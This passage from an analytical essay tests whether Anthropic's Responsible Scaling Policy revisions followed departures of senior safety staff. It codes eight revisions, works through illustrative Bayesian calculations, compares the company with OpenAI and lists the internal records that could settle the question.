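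Amodei's reasons concerned the pace of AI more than the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. But Anthropic was also under growing pressure from its critics. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and that Coxon spoke to them. Amodei did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason, but it may have helped make the company more cautious, which is the opposite of what the departure-driven explanation predicts.

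A count of resignations leaves out the people the company was moving into safety work. Amodei said it had transferred dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. This does not refute Karnofsky's fear that a long pause would badly damage the company, because he was thinking of delays that might last years. A six-week delay is still a real setback when competitors are only a few months apart.

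The announcement gives outsiders less to rely on than a rule would, because Anthropic will decide for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Amodei also wrote that the company "would stop" if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a stronger promise than any in the current RSP, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

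Amodei hopes to turn the voluntary steps into formal policy over time, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

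## What one low-turnover company can show about departures

Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024, before any senior safety leader had left. This one case is enough to refute the claim that policies weaken only after such an exit. Exits might still always lead to weakening, or make it more likely, but a company that few people leave offers little evidence about either possibility because it has few exits to study.

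General definitions of a cause vary in the same way, as Chatterjee (2009) explains. Most people who worry about safety departures probably mean only that departures make the policy more likely to weaken. On that view, a departure and commercial pressure might together produce a change that neither would have produced alone, and the policy could still weaken when nobody had left.

### Coding the eight revisions

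In the table below, a revision is "weaker" if it only loosened provisions, "stronger" if it only tightened them and "mixed" if it did both. The exit column covers senior safety leaders who left in the 90 days before the revision took effect. It leaves out John Schulman because Anthropic never announced him as the head of a safety team.

| Version | Effective date | Direction | Exit in the previous 90 days? |
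|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mixed, mostly weaker | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mixed | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker | No |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Mixed | Yes, Sharma (15 days) |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Unclear | Yes, Sharma (52 days) |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stronger | Yes, Sharma (79 days) |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Mixed | None known |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Mixed | None known |

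Six of the eight revisions loosened part of the policy, and only one of those six followed a known departure. Version 3.2, the only revision that tightened the policy without loosening any of it, came less than three months after Sharma resigned.

Version 3.1 is hard to classify. Anthropic said readers could have taken the old AI research threshold to cover a model that doubled researchers' productivity, and it ruled out that reading. Doubling productivity is probably easier than doubling the pace of progress, so the clarification may have raised the threshold. Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive.

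The table's entries for versions 3.3 and 3.4 are the least certain. News reports later in 2026 said several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, so the table may be missing a departure from that spring or summer.

### What happens under other codings

A supporter of the departure explanation could object that this coding is too strict. Schulman was a prominent alignment researcher, and a new Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, although McCandlish stayed at the company. The next table counts these events as leadership changes, separately and together.

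| What counts as a leadership change | Loosening revisions in 2024–25 without one | Is a change necessary for weakening? |
|---|---|---|
| Exits, leaving out Schulman | 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 | No |
| Those exits plus the handover | 2.1 and 2.2 | No |
| Exits, including Schulman | 2.0 and 2.2 | No |
| Exits including Schulman, plus the handover | 2.2 | No |
| The same events, with a 100-day window | None | Possibly |

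The conclusion holds under every coding with a 90-day window, but in the fourth row it holds by only seven days, because Version 2.2 took effect 97 days after news organisations reported Schulman's departure. With a 100-day window, all three revisions in the main period would follow a change of some kind.

That result requires three choices that favour the explanation. One of them, counting the handover as a departure, changes the claim being tested, because McCandlish stayed at the company.

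If we count only exits, version 2.0 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that departures explain the revisions. No senior safety leader had left since the policy began, so using a longer window doesn't change the result. Paul Christiano did leave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that April, and Luke Muehlhauser left the board in May. Counting them could support a claim about outside overseers, but the usual claim is about safety staff.

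Any window that ends on the effective date is also based on when Anthropic published a change rather than when it decided on one. Anthropic was working on version 2.0 at least five months before it took effect, and on version 3.0 for about a year. A 90-day window can therefore match a revision with an exit that came after the important decisions, as probably happened with Sharma, and miss one that came as drafting began.

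### Whether exits are followed by weakening

If Schulman counts, the record contains two exits by senior safety figures. Anthropic loosened the policy within 90 days of each, which is consistent with the claim that such an exit is sufficient to cause a loosening.

This is weak support, because Anthropic changed the policy so often. Of the 1,023 days between the first version and version 3.4, 447 fell within the 90 days before a revision that loosened something. A departure on a random day would therefore have had about a 44% chance of being followed by such a revision within 90 days. For two departures on unrelated random days, the chance that both would be is about a fifth.

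A single departure that was not followed by a weakening of the policy would refute the claim. The closest candidate is Jacob Coxon's resignation. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon announced it on Tuesday 8 September 2026. But Coxon did not lead a safety team, and the 90-day window after the announcement runs until 7 December.

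Testing whether exits make weakening *more likely* means comparing the periods after exits with other periods, including those when the policy stayed the same. A list of revisions includes only the times it changed. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, observes that comparative case studies often select their cases by outcome in this way. This is fine for testing whether exits are necessary for weakening, since that claim predicts an exit before every weakening. It is a serious flaw for testing a claim about likelihood, because calculating how often weakening follows a period without exits requires counting the periods when the policy didn't change.

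### How far one case should shift opinion

Evidence that fails to refute a claim can still make it less credible. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much.

Suppose the departure explanation gives a 0.2 chance that a company will loosen its policy when nobody has left. A rival explanation, based on commercial pressure or design flaws, gives a 0.6 chance. Someone who considers the two equally likely then learns of one weakening without an exit. The probability of the departure explanation falls from 0.5 to

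0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

A second case, independent of the first, multiplies in the same numbers again:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10.

The size of the drop depends on how large a role departures are supposed to play. If policies weaken only when staff leave, a single clear case of weakening without a departure reduces the explanation's probability to zero. A more modest version might hold that departures raise the chance of weakening from 0.5 to 0.7. The same case would then lower the explanation's probability only from 0.5 to about 0.45. Anthropic's record therefore counts against the view that departures are the main reason policies weaken, but it is only weak evidence against the view that they are one influence among several.

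The example also holds only if there are no other possible explanations and just one of the two is right. In practice, one provision could have changed because of design flaws, another because of competition and a third because of a departure.

Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warn that formal calculations of this kind may be impractical beyond illustrative examples, though they regard probability as the ideal for such inference. The calculation is hard to do with Anthropic's record because we would first have to decide what counts as a case.

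Suppose each calendar quarter is a case. Anthropic loosened the policy in three of the nine quarters from the last quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. If Schulman is excluded, nobody relevant left during that time. The three loosenings are evidence against the departure explanation, but the six quarters without one support it, because the chance of no change was 0.8 under that explanation and only 0.4 under its rival. With the same invented numbers, and treating the quarters as independent, the probability of the departure explanation would *rise* from 0.5 to about 0.70.

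Anthropic's record does not strongly support the departure explanation. Critics who say that companies relax burdensome rules expected Anthropic to do so only when a rule was about to constrain it, which would not happen in most quarters. The 0.2 and 0.6 make sense as the chances that Anthropic weakens a rule when it has a reason to reconsider it. Outsiders can see only the occasions that ended in a published change. If Anthropic considered loosening a rule in 2024 and gave up because a safety leader objected, that would support the departure explanation but would not appear in the changelog.

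### Why the 2025 revisions are not two separate cases

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 seem too closely connected to count as two separate cases, and the 0.10 figure is based on counting them that way. They took effect 44 days apart, while Anthropic was preparing to release the same model, Claude Opus 4. The same chief executive and RSO had the power to propose changes, and Holden Karnofsky was working on the policy throughout. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he reported to the RSO and advised teams on how to meet the ASL-3 commitments, though he does not say that he wrote either revision.

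Whatever led Anthropic to loosen the policy in March was therefore probably still present in May, so the first revision made the second less surprising. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after the first loosening the chance of a second is 0.7 under the departure explanation and 0.9 under its rival. The second revision then lowers the departure explanation's probability from 0.25 to 0.21, not to 0.10. If the first revision made the second certain under both explanations, the probability would stay at 0.25.

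Version 2.0 is a better second case because Anthropic prepared it under a different Responsible Scaling Officer and before Karnofsky joined full-time. But it is not fully independent of the first case, since the same founders were in charge.

Counting Schulman's departure as an exit further reduces the evidence against the departure explanation, because version 2.1 then becomes a weakening that followed an exit, as that explanation predicts. If the departure explanation gives a 0.8 chance of weakening after an exit and the rival explanation still gives 0.6, version 2.1 raises the probability of the departure explanation from 0.5 to 0.57. Treating version 2.2 as an independent case without an exit then lowers that probability to 0.31, about three times the 0.10 from two independent cases without exits.

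The two figures differ only in how we classify Schulman, who spent about six months at the company. The lower end of the range seems more reasonable, since nobody has shown that he defended anything version 2.1 loosened. But he might have done so privately, and the estimate should allow for that.

### The limits of comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

OpenAI seems the natural comparison for Anthropic because it lost many safety staff and also loosened its commitments. It loosened them in April 2025, between Anthropic's two revisions that spring. The similar timing is consistent with a shared cause, such as competition.

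A comparison between two companies cannot show much more than that. As Seawright explains in a discussion of research methods, differences unrelated to the question may balance out within each group in a large study, but they cannot when each group contains only one case. Anthropic is unusual in several other ways, and each of them affects the whole comparison.

Jan Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and their moves reduced OpenAI's safety staff while adding to Anthropic's. Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI, and Coxon worked at both companies. The difference between the two companies' policies therefore reflects both OpenAI's loss of safety researchers and Anthropic's gain.

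Departures from one company could also weaken another's policy. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed for looser safeguards when competitors are careless. If departures made OpenAI less careful and Anthropic relaxed its own rules in response, those departures would have weakened Anthropic's policy even if Anthropic had lost no one. Nobody has shown that this happened.

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who together propose changes to the policy, are co-founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. Few safety leaders elsewhere have such strong reasons to stay, so we can't infer from Amodei and Kaplan's long tenure how long an ordinary safety researcher would tolerate a weakening policy.

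A departure could most directly affect the policy by removing someone able to block a change. Because of Anthropic's low turnover, this has never happened there. The people with that power stayed and loosened the policy themselves. This counts against the idea that a policy is safe as long as the people who first wrote it remain in charge, but it does not show what would happen if they left.

Even the founders' eventual departure would be hard to interpret, because the system for electing the board would also change. According to KSL, once most of the founders have gone and their special shares no longer exist, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms.

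**Counting loosened provisions would exaggerate the retreat of the company that had promised the most.** Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, as GovAI notes, and its first version included a commitment to pause. A company that never promised to pause can't weaken that promise. If one company makes 20 demanding commitments and drops ten, while another makes five easy ones and keeps them all, the first has weakened its policy far more but may still be more tightly bound.

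**People may stay because they favour the change.** Low turnover is a useful test only if the people who stayed would have defended the old rules. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, reports that a common attitude towards version 3.0 was reluctant agreement and sadness. If most safety staff felt that way, few would have had a reason to leave. Anthropic's record would then show that a policy can weaken when safety staff accept the change, but not whether determined opponents could have stopped it by staying.

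*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. His agreement is not evidence that he opposed the rewrite, because someone can think that AI companies are gambling with people's lives and still think version 3.0 was an improvement.

Comparing policy texts may also miss the main damage that departures do. Karnofsky thinks policies like the RSP get most of their effect from having "some people who take them seriously" inside the company. If he is right, losing those employees could make a company less careful even if its policy stayed the same. Committed staff can also keep up a good practice after the policy stops requiring it.

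### The records that would decide it

Anthropic's public records describe the finished changes well but contain little about how the company arrived at them. The policy requires a changelog, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. By late May 2026, Anthropic had published marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for each update after 3.0. Its policy page listed none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which made the broadest changes.

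Dated drafts would be more useful because they would show the order of events. If a January 2025 draft of version 2.1 had already dropped the promise to define the next safety level, Schulman's departure could not have caused the change, unless he had already announced internally that he was leaving. If the promise stayed in every draft until he left and disappeared soon afterwards, the departure explanation would look much stronger. Drafts of version 3.0 would show whether Anthropic had abandoned the duty to pause while Sharma was still there to object.

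Drafts would not show who had defended a provision, so internal objections matter too. Some must exist in writing. When Karnofsky sought private feedback on previews of version 3.0, he received many questions, mostly about how different audiences would interpret it. The comments would help only if researchers could match them to people who later left. They could also show whether the company was already ignoring those people. If it was, their departure would have made little difference.

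Anthropic's system for reporting noncompliance would not fill this gap. Anthropic promises to document each report it receives and to update the board every quarter. In February 2026 it also gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. But both channels are for violations of current rules, so an employee who thinks a proposed rule is too weak has no reason to use either.

Records from the board and the LTBT would show whether anyone with formal influence resisted the revisions. The most useful records would be the votes on each revision, the trust's advice and any changes the company made in response. They could also show whether the advice became less critical after Christiano and Jason Matheny, the trustees who knew most about AI and security, left. The trustees could publish their advice on each revision, just as the trust contributed a commentary on other matters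 to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

The most valuable records may be of proposals that Anthropic rejected, because the published policy doesn't show when a safety leader blocked a proposal to loosen it. If the same proposal passed a few months after that person left, that would be about the best evidence a single company could provide that departures explain the revisions. The best evidence against that explanation would probably be a record showing that safety leaders proposed the loosening themselves.

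Anthropic would have good reasons not to publish all of this, since drafts could reveal security weaknesses and employees might write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read their comments. But the company already commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer could check the dates of drafts and who objected to them, and publish only the conclusions.

Even complete records from Anthropic would explain only its own revisions. To find out whether departures make companies more likely to weaken their safety rules, researchers would need similar records from several companies facing similar pressure, including some that lost safety leaders and kept their rules. Before looking at the results, they would also need to decide who counts as a safety leader and how long after a departure a revision still counts.

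Karnofsky expects there will probably be a version 4.0, which gives people with access to the company a chance to record who defends each provision before anyone leaves. Nobody seems to have done this for the earlier revisions.
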